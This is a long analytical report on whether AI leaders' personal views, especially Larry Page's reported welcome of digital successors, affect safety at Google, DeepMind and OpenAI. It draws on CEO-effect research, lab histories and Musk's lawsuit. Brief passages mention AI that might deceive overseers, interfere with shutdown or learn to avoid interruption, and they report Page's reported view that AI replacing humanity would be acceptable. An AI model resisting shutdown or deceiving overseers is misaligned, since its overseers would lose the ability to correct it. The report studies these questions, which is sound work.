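Researchers often measure a leader's importance by the "CEO effect", the share of the variation in a company result that is associated with who is chief executive, after accounting for the year, the industry and the company. Most estimates for profitability are near 15%.

Fitza (2014), in *The Use of Variance Decomposition in the Investigation of CEO Effects*, argued that most of the measured effect of chief executives is luck. In real data, they appeared to explain 17.7% of the variation in profits as a share of assets. When he replaced the profits with random numbers, a test that Quigley and Graffin (2017) later repeated in *Reaffirming the CEO Effect Is Significant and Much Larger Than Chance*, the effect should have been zero but averaged 13.3%. A chief executive usually serves for only a few years, and the average of a few random numbers rarely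 matches the company's long-run average. The method attributes the difference to the chief executive. After allowing for a margin of error, Fitza could distinguish only 3.9% to 5% from chance.

Quigley and Graffin replied that Fitza had used the wrong measure. Adding thousands of terms to a statistical model always makes it seem to explain more, so researchers commonly use an adjusted measure that penalizes each extra term. By that measure, the effect was 13% in the real data and zero in the random data. They also tried a multilevel model, which accounts for executives belonging to companies and companies to industries, and found an effect of 21.8% in the real data and 0.1% in the random data.

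Fitza (2017), in *How much do CEOs really matter?*, replied that under more realistic assumptions about chance, luck still accounts for most of the effect. This is plausible because the random test used a new number for every year, whereas real luck can last. If a rise in oil prices lifts a company's profits for four years, whoever is in charge will look talented. Quigley and Graffin showed that their method doesn't mistake luck that changes every year for a leader's influence, but this doesn't establish that leaders cause a fifth of the variation.

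Social responsibility should be less vulnerable to this problem, because companies choose their policies, unlike their profits. Wernicke, Sajko and Boone (2022) made this argument in *How much influence do CEOs have on company actions and outcomes?* and applied several methods to ratings of American companies' social responsibility. Their preferred method, which covered 1,199 chief executives at 819 companies, gave an effect of about 30%, while the other methods gave much smaller effects.

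| Method | What it credits to the chief executive | Share of variation in social responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Managers who moved | Only what recurs at a second company | 6.8% |
| Sequential analysis | What remains after year, industry and company averages | 12.7% |
| Movers and their colleagues | Also differences between chief executives at the same company | 15.3% |
| Multilevel model | Differences between chief executives, estimated together with the other levels | 22.3% |
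| Chief executive in context | Departure from what the chief executive inherited | 29.8% |

The samples differ, and the first row covers only 48 chief executives, but much of the spread in the estimates comes from the choice of comparison. Suppose three successive chief executives at a company score 5, 10 and 12. The company's average is 9, so under a method based on averages, the second gets credit for 1 point. Under the preferred method, which compares the second with the first, the second gets credit for 5. Neither comparison is obviously wrong, though comparing leaders with their predecessors would also give a new leader credit for a trend that was already under way.

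Wernicke and colleagues checked whether boards were changing leader and policy at the same time by looking only at the 359 cases in which the previous chief executive had died, fallen ill or retired normally. The effect was still 26.9%. The effect was lower for harmful or irresponsible conduct, at 21.2%, than for good works. Safety at an AI lab is mostly about preventing harm, so the lower figure may be the better guide.

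Even an accurate estimate of chief executives' share would measure differences between companies, not the level of safety they all reach. In the earlier illustration of two labs with opposed leaders, the leaders' attitudes account for all of the difference in safety between the labs, but a tight race causes most of the loss of safety at both.

### Executives and workplace injuries

Injuries at work offer a more direct test, because preventing them costs money and slows production. Qian, Balaji and colleagues (2024), in *Better safe than sorry*, used injury records for S&P 500 companies from 2002 to 2011 to compare chief executives who focus on avoiding losses with those who focus on making gains. Companies led by the loss-avoiders had fewer injuries. Qian and colleagues argue that gain-seekers impose heavier workloads. The gain-seekers' effect on injuries was stronger when companies had many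 opportunities for growth, as they do in AI.

Michel Magnan of Concordia University and two co-authors studied more than 500 chief executives over the same years (Claims Journal, 2026). They matched where each executive had lived between the ages of 5 and 15 to records of floods, hurricanes and other disasters. Executives from the tenth of counties with the worst damage ran companies with about 24% fewer injuries than comparable companies. The researchers suggest that living through a disaster makes people more concerned for others. That is only one plausible explanation, since exposure to a disaster is not a direct measure of belief, and people who grew up in those counties may differ in other ways.

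The difference was greater where the chief executive had more power relative to the board. Magnan said in a Concordia University news release (2026) that a powerful chief executive who believes in workplace safety will "have the leeway to make things happen".

Pressure from investors can matter on a similar scale. *Earnings expectations and employee safety* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017) found more injuries at companies that met or just beat analysts' profit forecasts than at those that missed or easily beat them. The companies with more injuries had increased workloads and cut optional spending. Magelssen (2017) puts the difference at roughly 12%. That is half the figure for childhood disasters, but the two are not directly comparable because the childhood figure describes an unusual tenth of executives, while the 12% describes companies under a particular kind of pressure. Outside attention can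 also help. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* reports lower injury rates at companies that more analysts follow.

The studies' findings conflict on whether financial pressure weakens a leader's influence. Magnan and colleagues found the largest difference where pressure to meet profit targets was intense, which suggests that values matter most when acting on them is expensive. Qian and colleagues found that a loss-averse chief executive made less difference after analysts downgraded the company, because the executive then worried more about letting shareholders down. Qian's result fits the race models better, but neither study involved a race that one company could win outright.

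Sean Tucker, a researcher quoted in ISHN's *New research links CEO behavior to workplace safety culture, injuries*, found that chief executives also affect injuries mostly by influencing their top managers, who then set an example for supervisors and front-line staff. Injuries are common enough for managers to count them and learn from them. AI labs lack this advantage with catastrophes that have not happened, so their leaders have to rely more on prior beliefs about the danger.

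### What carries over to AI labs

Founder control suggests that some AI leaders have unusually high discretion. Page and Brin can outvote all of Alphabet's other shareholders, which few chief executives in these studies could have done at their own companies. Much safety work is also voluntary, so leaders have a lot of freedom in how they handle it.

In Dessein and Santos's theoretical model in *Managerial Style and Attention*, small differences in managers' expertise can lead to large differences in their behavior when a company's environment is complex, because of where managers direct their limited attention. A leader who knows safety research well might therefore run a lab very differently from one who doesn't, even if the two agree about human replacement.

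Dependence on outside money and computing power limits a chief executive's influence, even for a founder who controls the votes. Wernicke and colleagues found a CEO effect of 32.9% at companies that had plenty of spare resources when the chief executive took over, and 27% at those that had few. The effect differed by about as much between industries that give executives a lot of discretion and those that give them little. By this measure, Alphabet's leaders should have more freedom than OpenAI's, because Alphabet can pay for AI with advertising profits. Anthropic's leaders may lose some freedom once the company sells shares and has profit forecasts to meet.

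These gaps of about six points are modest, but they come from companies with fairly ordinary leadership. Wernicke and colleagues' preferred method compares a chief executive with a predecessor, and Bertrand and Schoar's relies on managers who have moved between companies, so neither can measure the effects of the many founders who have run a single company from the start. Those effects could be well above the usual range.

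A reasonable estimate is that chief executives account for 7% to 30% of the differences in voluntary social conduct among ordinary large companies. That share reflects everything about a leader, including skill, temperament and knowledge, so an attitude toward human replacement would normally explain only part of it.

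## Did Larry Page's views affect Google's AI safety conduct?

Larry Page, reportedly a successionist, has had real power over a leading AI company. He was chief executive of Google until 2015 and of its parent company, Alphabet, until December 2019, and he still holds more than a quarter of Alphabet's votes. For much of that time Google was well ahead of its rivals in AI, which gave its leaders freedom to act on their beliefs.

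### What Page reportedly said

Page has never published his views on AI succession. Outsiders know of them only through people who heard him argue with Elon Musk or who heard about the argument later.

The most detailed account comes from Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of AI. In *Life 3.0*, Tegmark (2017) describes a debate he witnessed between Page and Musk at a party in Napa Valley. Page argued that digital life was a natural and desirable next step in the evolution of the cosmos. He thought that life should spread through the galaxy and could do so only in digital form. He was almost certain that things would go well if people let digital minds be free and didn't try to stop or enslave them. Musk kept asking how he could be so confident that digital life wouldn't destroy everything people care about. At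 times Page called Musk "specieist" for treating some forms of life as inferior merely because they were made of silicon.

In *Ego, fear and money*, a New York Times investigation by Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023), two guests from the party recalled Page predicting that humans would eventually merge with intelligent machines, after which many kinds of intelligence would compete for resources and the best would win. According to Musk's biographer Isaacson (2023), in *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI*, Page asked why it would matter if machines surpassed humans, since a conscious machine would be just as valuable as a conscious person.

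Musk's own version goes further. In April 2026 he testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI, which he had co-founded as a counterweight to Google. According to Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* (2026), he said that he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page had replied that this would be fine as long as AI survived.

Tegmark and Musk describe Page's attitude differently. In Tegmark's account, Page approves of succession but expects a good outcome, so he might neglect safety simply because he thinks disaster is unlikely. In Musk's testimony, Page would accept human extinction. In the two-lab illustration, the Page whom Musk describes would give disaster a high value, d, while the Page whom Tegmark describes would mostly disagree about how probable it was. Tegmark was there and shared many of Musk's worries, yet he doesn't report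 the remark about extinction.

Tegmark's wording is also a paraphrase. Truthdig's *The Endgame of Edgelord Eschatology* puts it in quotation marks as if Page had said it, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

### How reliable is the story?

The sources disagree about when the argument took place. Tegmark dates the party to July 18, 2015, and Metz and colleagues also place the argument that July, during Musk's 44th birthday celebration. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Musk's testimony also put it in 2015. Isaacson places it at Musk's 2013 birthday party. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, a summary of a Wall Street Journal essay, gives 2017, the year Tegmark's book came out.

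The 2015 date is the best supported. Isaacson's chronology is questionable elsewhere, since he places the meeting of DeepMind's safety council before Musk saw President Obama in May 2015, while Metz and colleagues date the council meeting to August 14. But Musk and Page may have had the argument more than once, since Isaacson writes that Musk brought up the dangers of AI almost obsessively when he stayed at Page's house.

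The date of the quarrel matters because Google bought DeepMind, a London AI company, in January 2014. If the quarrel happened in 2013, Musk tried to block the sale after hearing Page dismiss human survival. If it happened in 2015, Page had already agreed to outside oversight of DeepMind when he called Musk a specieist.

Musk has an interest in the story. He was seeking more than $150 billion from OpenAI and Microsoft, and his case depended on the claim that OpenAI began as a charitable alternative to Google. "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'specieist,'" he told the jury. He also owns a rival lab, xAI, which he acknowledged is run for profit, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, attributed the lawsuit to "sour grapes", and Courthouse News reported that he criticized Musk for changing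 his position on a for-profit OpenAI.

TechCrunch's *At his OpenAI trial, Musk relitigates an old friendship* notes that Musk had never told the story under oath before. Lying under oath carries penalties, but an oath does little to make someone's memory of a private conversation more than ten years ago more accurate. Page was not a party to the case.

The outline of the story predates both the lawsuit and OpenAI, though. *How Elon Musk lost a friend over AI* (Thier, 2023) cites Ashlee Vance's 2015 biography of Musk, which describes his fear that Page might naively be working on "the end of mankind and some evil AI". Musk has sometimes told the story more cautiously. He told the podcaster Lex Fridman that Page did not care about AI safety, "or at least at the time he didn't" (Fortune, 2023), and he told Tucker Carlson that this was "at least my perception".

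Page does not appear to have responded in public, which could mean that he agrees with the account or only that he rarely talks to journalists. One of his few relevant public remarks fits poorly with Musk's testimony. Thier recalls that in 2014 Page said he would rather give his money to Musk than to charity, because Musk wanted to go to Mars "to back up humanity", which Page called "a worthy goal". A person could say this and still welcome digital successors, but it would be an odd remark from someone content with human extinction.

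Page probably did defend digital successors and call Musk a specieist, since several people heard him. The claim that he would have accepted everyone's death comes only from Musk.

### The safeguards DeepMind asked for

Page had an early chance to act on his views when Google bought DeepMind. According to Metz and colleagues, DeepMind's founders required any buyer to agree that nobody would use its technology for military purposes and that an independent board of technologists and ethicists would oversee any artificial general intelligence it built. Facebook offered the founders more money but refused the conditions. Google, with Page as chief executive, accepted them and paid $650 million.

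This fits poorly with the claim that a successionist will resist safeguards. One of the two conditions may even have appealed to Page. Tegmark writes that Page's two main worries about AI were that paranoia would delay the digital utopia and that the military might take AI over. So his reported beliefs would give him a reason to keep AI away from armies and a reason to distrust a board that might slow it down. Google eventually dropped its opposition to military work, but years after Page had left management.

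The ethics board achieved very little. It met on August 14, 2015, at Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, four days after Google announced that Sundar Pichai would succeed Page as chief executive. Page, Hassabis, Musk, Google chairman Eric Schmidt and investor Reid Hoffman attended. Isaacson calls this the board's only meeting and reports that Musk thought the whole thing was worthless.

Page may have let the board lapse because he saw no need for it, but Musk gave Google another reason. By the end of the year, Musk and Hoffman were backing OpenAI, a direct competitor. *Book review*, a review of a book about DeepMind, quotes a passage in which Hassabis is angry that the two men, who he thought had listened to DeepMind's plans in good faith, then used what they heard against him. After that, any company would hesitate to brief an outside board again, regardless of its chief executive's views on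 humanity.

DeepMind's leaders then spent years asking for more independence. Their proposals included a partial spinout and a legal structure of the kind nonprofits use. According to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021), Google ended the talks in April 2021, and an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives was to review DeepMind's work instead. Page had stepped down from Alphabet sixteen months earlier, but Alphabet had not granted DeepMind independence while he was in charge either.

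A company that has paid hundreds of millions of dollars for a laboratory has an ordinary reason to keep control of what the laboratory invents. Still, if Page's views had any effect, it was most likely on the board. He had the authority in 2014 and 2015 to make it permanent and give it legal power, and a chief executive who dreaded human replacement might have insisted on doing so.

### Page's authority beside Google's conduct

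Page's authority shrank in stages, which makes it possible to check whether Google's conduct changed at the same times.

| Period | Page's authority | Google's conduct |
|---|---|---|
| January 2014 to late 2015 | Chief executive of Google | Buys DeepMind and accepts its conditions; the ethics board meets once |
| Late 2015 to December 2019 | Chief executive of Alphabet, while Pichai runs Google | Publishes early research on controlling AI; leaves DeepMind's request for independence unresolved |
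| December 2019 to November 2022 | Board member and large shareholder | Ends the independence talks; withholds its best chatbots from the general public |
| Since November 2022 | Board member and large shareholder, reportedly consulted about ChatGPT | Releases Bard, merges its AI laboratories, adopts a safety framework, publishes some safety information late |

The research on control deserves some weight because customers would not have noticed its absence. In 2016, Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong, whose race model appears earlier, published a method for interrupting a learning AI without teaching it to avoid interruption. That year, several Google researchers, including Dario Amodei, also helped write a widely read list of practical problems in AI safety. Page ran Alphabet at the time, and there is no public sign that he discouraged such work, as someone who objected to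 "enslaving" digital minds might have. But a few researchers cost a company of Alphabet's size almost nothing, so this is better evidence that he tolerated the work than that he supported it.

Google's caution about chatbots came later. In January 2020 it described a chatbot called Meena but did not release a public demonstration, citing concerns about safety and bias. It announced a more advanced one, LaMDA, in May 2021, and in August 2022 let small groups of people try a restricted version. OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public on November 30, 2022, and Google released its own chatbot, Bard, less than four months later.

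Google's conduct changed more when a serious rival arrived than when Page left. Page gave up his last executive post in December 2019, when Google had a comfortable lead, and the company stayed cautious for almost three more years. It sped up within weeks of ChatGPT's appearance, although its chief executive and main shareholders had not changed. If Page's attitude had been driving Google's conduct, we would expect the larger change to follow his departure.

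This fits the race models, in which a front-runner has time for precautions until its lead shrinks. Musk has said that Google once employed two-thirds or three-quarters of the world's AI talent. Those figures are guesses and he had reasons to exaggerate, but few people in the industry doubted that Google was ahead.

The comparison has two weaknesses. Google had no chatbot worth releasing for most of Page's time as chief executive, so nobody knows whether he would have held one back. He was also more involved after 2019 than his titles suggest. The New York Times reported in January 2023 that Pichai had called in Page and Brin to discuss ChatGPT, and that the founders had reviewed Google's AI strategy, approved plans and suggested ways to add chatbot features to search. It also described a Google presentation about "recalibrating" the risk the company would accept and a faster internal review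 for fairness and ethics.

Page therefore returned around the time Google became less careful. His views could have made him more comfortable with that. But Pichai had already declared an emergency, and almost any large shareholder would have wanted Google to respond to a product that threatened its main business. Metz and colleagues note that the share price had fallen 11% three months after ChatGPT's release.

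Brin, who has not been reported to share Page's views on digital successors, has since been much more visible than Page in Google's AI work. He returned to work with the teams that build Gemini, Google's family of AI models, and in early 2025 urged them to work longer hours to win what he called the final race to AGI. If a founder's influence explains Google's haste, there is better evidence of Brin's influence than of Page's.

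### What the haste looked like

Competitive pressure affected Google's safety reviews. In April 2023 Bloomberg reported that a Google manager responsible for AI principles had overruled members of her team who thought Bard was not ready and could cause harm. She replied that the decision was not hers alone, and that senior managers had chosen a limited, experimental launch after considering the risks. That same week Google merged its two main AI laboratories, DeepMind and Google Brain. *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023) describes the merger as an effort to keep from falling behind.

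Google also wrote more safety rules in this period than it ever had under Page. In May 2024 it published its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets "critical capability levels", the points at which a model could do severe harm without extra protection, for example by giving an amateur serious help with a biological weapon. Google committed to testing its models regularly for signs that they were approaching these levels. If a model got close before the protections were ready, the company would pause deployment or development, or take other steps such as more precise testing. This is a weak pledge to pause, because Google could choose the other steps instead.

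Google has revised the framework more than once. In February 2025, it recommended how strongly to guard models against theft at each level and added an approach to AI that might deceive its overseers. It also warned that its own adoption of the measures might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. In September 2025, it added harmful manipulation as a category of danger and covered models that might interfere with people's ability to direct them or shut them down.

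So the framework became broader, but part of it now depends on what rivals do. One would expect that condition from a company in a close race. The new attention to shutdown is hard to attribute to Page, a shareholder who wanted digital minds to be free, though he may never have read the framework.

Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro raised doubts about whether the company follows its safety rules when they are inconvenient. It released the model, then its most capable, on March 25, 2025, without a model card, the document in which a developer reports a model's abilities and safety tests. Google published a short card about three weeks later, and critics complained that it contained little about dangerous capabilities. Google said that the first release was experimental, that it had tested the model for safety, and that it would publish fuller documentation later. In August, 60 British politicians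 signed a letter accusing the company of breaking international transparency commitments it had made in Seoul in 2024.

The late report was a lapse, because people were using the model before outsiders could check how Google had tested it. But it is weak evidence that Page's views affected Google's conduct, since he had been out of management for more than five years and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April with no such report.

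### Caution for commercial reasons, and other people in charge

Google had a strong commercial motive for its restraint before 2022, so that restraint may not show that a company with a successionist founder can be careful. Google earns most of its money from advertisements beside search results, and a chatbot that answers a question directly leaves fewer results to advertise against. Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator’s dilemma* calls this an innovator's dilemma, the usual term for a successful company's hesitation to sell something that would undermine its best product.

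Google also had more to lose from errors than a startup did. In December 2022, CNBC reported that Pichai and Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, had told staff that a chatbot's mistakes could damage Google's reputation, so it had to move more conservatively than a small company. Their concern was reasonable. When an advertisement for Bard contained a mistake about a space telescope in February 2023, Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value in a day.

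The risks that led Google to hold back Meena and LaMDA were mostly that the chatbots might give false, biased or offensive answers. An executive could care about those risks without caring whether AI replaces humanity, so Google's caution is weak evidence of whether Page was concerned about replacement.

The people who ran Google's AI work also seem to have held different views from Page's. Hassabis was worried about AI before Musk was. Isaacson writes that in their first conversation at SpaceX, Musk said a colony on Mars could preserve human consciousness if civilization collapsed on Earth, and Hassabis told him to add superintelligent machines to his list of threats. Musk then invested $5 million in DeepMind to keep an eye on it.

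*Book review* reports that Hassabis hoped to manage the danger by gathering the best developers into a single team. In May 2023 he signed a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age* discusses his 2026 proposal for a standards body within the US government to oversee the companies that build the most powerful models. Pichai has said less about humanity's long-term future, but he told CBS in 2023 that the speed of AI and its potential for harm kept him up at night.

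Their views did not stop Google from speeding up. Soon after ChatGPT appeared, Hassabis said in Time's *DeepMind’s CEO Helped Take AI Mainstream. Now He’s Urging Caution*, "I would advocate not moving fast and breaking things." He was warning against recklessness and did not rule out speed. A few months later he was leading the merged laboratory that Google had created to move faster. If a worried leader and an unworried one would both have accelerated in those months, competition explains more of Google's conduct than either leader's beliefs do.

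Page may have had more effect through the people and companies he acquired than through any safety decision. He wanted DeepMind after seeing its software play Atari games, and Google's money then let it grow far faster than it could have alone. Tegmark guessed that if superintelligent digital life spreads through the universe in his lifetime, it will be because of Page's decisions. But Facebook was also bidding for DeepMind, and would have bought it without the conditions Google accepted. Page's enthusiasm may have hastened powerful AI and also left DeepMind with somewhat more protection than Facebook offered.

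### Records that could settle it

Researchers could use internal documents to distinguish Page's influence from the company's ordinary interests. The most useful documents from his years in charge would be the agreement that created DeepMind's ethics board, the minutes of the board's meeting and any messages about why it did not meet again. The journalist Hal Hodson reported in 2019 that the agreement would have given the board control over any AGI that DeepMind built. Google has not published the agreement, and DeepMind declined to name the board's members.

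Records of the independence talks would show whether Page supported DeepMind, opposed it or left the matter to others. Notes from the founders' meetings in December 2022 would show whether he argued for accepting more risk, and why. It would suggest he was responding to competition if he argued that Google was losing users, or acting on his beliefs if he argued that people worry too much about AI.

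None of these records appears to be public. The evidence at Musk's trial concerned OpenAI. The antitrust cases against Google have made public many internal documents about search and advertising, but no known statement by Page on human replacement. Some evidence may no longer exist, because for years Google let employees' chat messages be deleted automatically, which judges in those cases criticized.

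Budget decisions would be the strongest evidence that Page's views affected Google's safety conduct. If he had refused money for research on controlling AI while approving similar sums for other speculative projects, neither competition nor a shortage of funds would explain the refusal. Alphabet under Page paid for internet balloons and research into extending human life, so it could have afforded a large safety team.

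## Did OpenAI's founding as a counterweight to Google bind its conduct?

Page's reported views may have had their largest effect outside Google. Musk testified in 2026 that OpenAI exists because Page called him a specieist. Musk had wanted the opposite of Google, an open-source nonprofit, according to Emirates 24/7's *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*. If he is right, a disagreement about human replacement led to the creation of a frontier lab, and the lab's founding safeguards should show whether a leader's fear of replacement can restrain a company for long.

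### Who proposed the lab

Emails that came out during Musk's lawsuit complicate his story, because they show that the proposal came from Sam Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator. On May 25, 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first", according to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit. Musk answered that this was probably worth a conversation. Altman sent a fuller plan on June 24, and Musk replied "Agree on all" that night.

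The party at which Page called Musk a specieist took place more than three weeks later, on July 18 according to the best evidence, so the insult can't have started OpenAI. An earlier argument might have. Fortune (2026) reports only that Musk's concerns crystallized in a 2015 meeting with Page, and Musk had worried about Page for some time. His fear probably made him receptive to an idea Altman already had.

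Musk had more influence on the size of the lab. In November 2015 he told the other founders that announcing $100 million would sound hopeless beside what Google and Facebook were spending. He wanted them to announce $1 billion and promised to cover whatever others didn't provide. He put in about $38 million, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). He testified that he recruited Ilya Sutskever, a leading Google researcher, and that Page never spoke to him again. Without Musk, Altman might have found other backers, but the lab would probably have started smaller.

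### Fear of machines and fear of one person's power

In the June plan, Altman wrote that safety "should be a first-class requirement". The lab would create the first general AI and use it to empower individuals, because he thought a future with widely distributed power seemed safest. A foundation would own the technology. When it was not obvious how to use it for the good of the world, five people would decide. Altman proposed himself, Musk, Bill Gates and two other technology billionaires. Researchers' financial rewards would not depend on what they built.

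Much of the worry in the founders' emails is about who would control AI. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that a DeepMind victory would be very bad news because of the company's "one mind to rule the world philosophy". In September 2017 Sutskever and another co-founder, Greg Brockman, told Musk they shared his fear that Demis Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship". Hassabis, unlike Page, has no reputation for welcoming digital successors, so a founder could fear his success without thinking he would accept human replacement.

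The co-founders also gave different reasons under oath for starting OpenAI. Musk spoke of Page's indifference to human survival, though The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that he also complained that Google had all the money, computers and talent. Altman testified that they founded it partly because no one person should control AGI, however good their intentions. Each account suited the speaker's case, since OpenAI argued in its defense that Musk had sued because he could not have sole control.

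The emails may exaggerate how much the founders cared about power. Both sides chose the emails for a lawsuit about who owned and ran the company, so messages about control were the most useful. Some messages do express fear of extinction. "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies," Brockman wrote in January 2018.

A lab that fears a machine nobody can control should be careful about publishing its methods, while a lab that fears one powerful owner has reason to spread the technology widely, as OpenAI's name suggested it would. In January 2016 a correspondent warned Musk that releasing AI openly might increase the risk to the world. Sutskever told the other founders that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and that sharing research was useful for recruitment until then. Musk replied, "Yup," so less than a month after the launch, at least two founders had agreed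 that openness, the lab's best-known safeguard, was temporary.

In 2017 the founders' fear that one person would hold too much power came to include Musk. They had concluded that AGI would require billions of dollars in computing power, and most of them wanted to create a for-profit company to raise the money. OpenAI (2024) published emails and messages in which Musk sought more than half the shares and "initial control", and says that he also insisted on being chief executive. Musk wrote that he would soon have less control, with about a quarter of the influence on a board of sixteen. Brockman and Sutskever thought he might decide to keep control, and OpenAI rejected his terms.

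This is the clearest case of the founding purpose changing what OpenAI did. The founders turned down Musk, their main funder, who stopped paying for new work and resigned from the board in February 2018. But their motives were mixed. Musk's terms would have left them with much less power, and Brockman and Sutskever admitted that the prospect of making money within two or three years had been driving their decisions. They also told Altman that they could not fully trust his judgment, and asked whether AGI was truly his main motivation.

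### From nonprofit to public benefit corporation

Brockman wanted OpenAI to keep what he called the moral high ground. In January 2018 he listed what this would take, beginning with trying hard to remain a nonprofit. Just over a year later, OpenAI created a for-profit arm.

| From | Legal form | What investors can earn | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | Nonprofit | Nothing | The nonprofit's board |
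| March 2019 | "Capped-profit" company under the nonprofit | At most 100 times their investment, in the first round | The nonprofit's board, on which only a minority may hold a financial stake |
| October 2025 | Public benefit corporation under the OpenAI Foundation | No fixed limit | The Foundation, which appoints and can replace the company's directors |

The cost of computing explains these changes better than any shift in attitudes toward humanity. In July 2017 Sutskever estimated that the hardware for building AGI would cost up to $10 billion. That September, Brockman and Sutskever thought a determined effort could raise hundreds of millions in donations, while Altman was confident only of tens of millions. Holden Karnofsky, who ran the foundation Open Philanthropy, disliked the move toward profit and may have offered more money if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit. Altman mentioned a figure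 of $100 million, about 1% of Sutskever's upper estimate.

Musk, the founder who talked most about human replacement, reached the same conclusion about money. He told Brockman in July 2017 that a nonprofit had been right at first but might no longer be, and his wealth manager registered a for-profit company for the purpose that September. In December 2018, after leaving, he wrote that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". A lab under Musk would probably have abandoned the pure nonprofit structure too.

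The 2019 arrangement kept some of the original restraint. Investors agreed in writing that OpenAI's duty to its mission came before their returns, and directors with a financial stake could not vote when the two conflicted. Any returns above the investors' caps belonged to the nonprofit. If AGI had produced the enormous profits that OpenAI predicted, the nonprofit would have received most of them.

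The 2025 restructuring ended that claim. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation received a 26% stake, then worth about $130 billion, and a right to more shares if the price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. OpenAI (2024) had argued that a successful business would leave the nonprofit better funded. The Foundation is better funded than a charity that relies on donations, but it now has a smaller share of the largest possible gains.

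Critics thought OpenAI's founders had ruled out the restructuring. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* argues that OpenAI's founding articles created a legally enforceable duty to favor the public over investors. It quotes Brockman as saying that OpenAI's goal was for AGI to go well, not necessarily to be the one to build it. The attorneys general of California and Delaware let the restructuring go ahead with conditions, so the public's interest had some legal force, but not enough to preserve OpenAI's original structure.

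Another limit on investors seems to have ended in April 2026. Under a clause that had been in place for years, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison (2026), a programmer who traced the clause through OpenAI's web pages, found that it appeared to end on April 27.

OpenAI also removed the word "safely" from its mission statement (Gioino, 2026, *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*). The change came in 2024, when OpenAI cut the statement to a single sentence about benefiting all of humanity (Willison, 2026, *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*). A mission statement is weak evidence of conduct, and OpenAI still publishes safety commitments elsewhere.

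### The board's consent to dangerous releases

In November 2015 Altman proposed that OpenAI's bylaws require the board's consent before the release of any technology that might compromise the safety of humanity. Researchers' employment contracts would refer to the rule. Musk's reply dealt with other matters, such as whether Y Combinator stock would give staff the wrong incentives. The exchange doesn't show whether the founders adopted the rule.

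In 2019 OpenAI delayed releasing the full version of GPT-2, a text generator, because it was unsure how people would use it. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) calls this worry misplaced but credits it with leading OpenAI to "iterative deployment", the practice of releasing successive models so that society can adapt to each. This makes release part of the safety strategy, a change from the 2015 proposal, which treated release as the danger.

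By 2022 the board was not closely involved in launches. Helen Toner, then a director, later said the board had learned about ChatGPT on Twitter. ChatGPT posed little threat to humanity's survival, so its launch would not have broken the proposed rule. But directors can't judge whether a product is dangerous before its launch if nobody tells them about it.

The board also had less power in practice than on paper. In November 2023 it fired Altman, but most employees threatened to leave, and he returned within days. Toner and Tasha McCauley, who had both voted to remove him, lost their seats. The founders had worried about giving one person legal control, but had not planned for a chief executive whom the staff would follow to another company.

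OpenAI has since restored something like the consent rule by giving a board committee, the Safety and Security Committee, the final say over major releases. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits only on the Foundation's board and attends the company's board meetings without a vote. The founders' idea now has a clearer place in OpenAI's structure than it had when ChatGPT came out, although the committee deliberates in private.

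### The promise to stop competing

OpenAI's 2018 charter contained the early commitment that would have been hardest to keep. OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race without time for precautions. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

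The founders may have meant this commitment sincerely, but OpenAI could almost always avoid acting on it. OpenAI would decide whether a rival shared its values, how close that rival was to AGI and whether OpenAI was closer. The charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, so people could disagree about when anyone was near it. The charter also left the details to case-by-case agreements, which no outsider had a right to demand.

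OpenAI came nearest to joining forces with a rival in November 2023, when the board fired Altman and then approached Dario Amodei about merging OpenAI with Anthropic. The directors were trying to persuade Amodei to replace Altman as chief executive, and there is no sign that they thought the charter's trigger had been met. Sutskever said in a deposition that Anthropic had at first expressed "excitement", according to Drew in *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition*. Palazzolo reports in *Anthropic Goes It Alone* that the idea didn't get very far.

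Altman left the charter's promise out of the principles he published in April 2026 (Euronews, 2026). In the closest passage, he expects periods when OpenAI will need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. Such collaboration would not require OpenAI to stop competing with those efforts. But OpenAI had not formally withdrawn the charter, which was still on its website in August 2026.

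### What the jury decided

Musk sued in 2024, claiming that Altman and Brockman had broken a promise to keep OpenAI a nonprofit and had unjustly enriched themselves. He wanted Altman removed, the for-profit structure undone and as much as $150 billion paid to charity. OpenAI's lawyers replied that his donations had come with no conditions, that he himself had wanted a for-profit company, and that OpenAI had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind.

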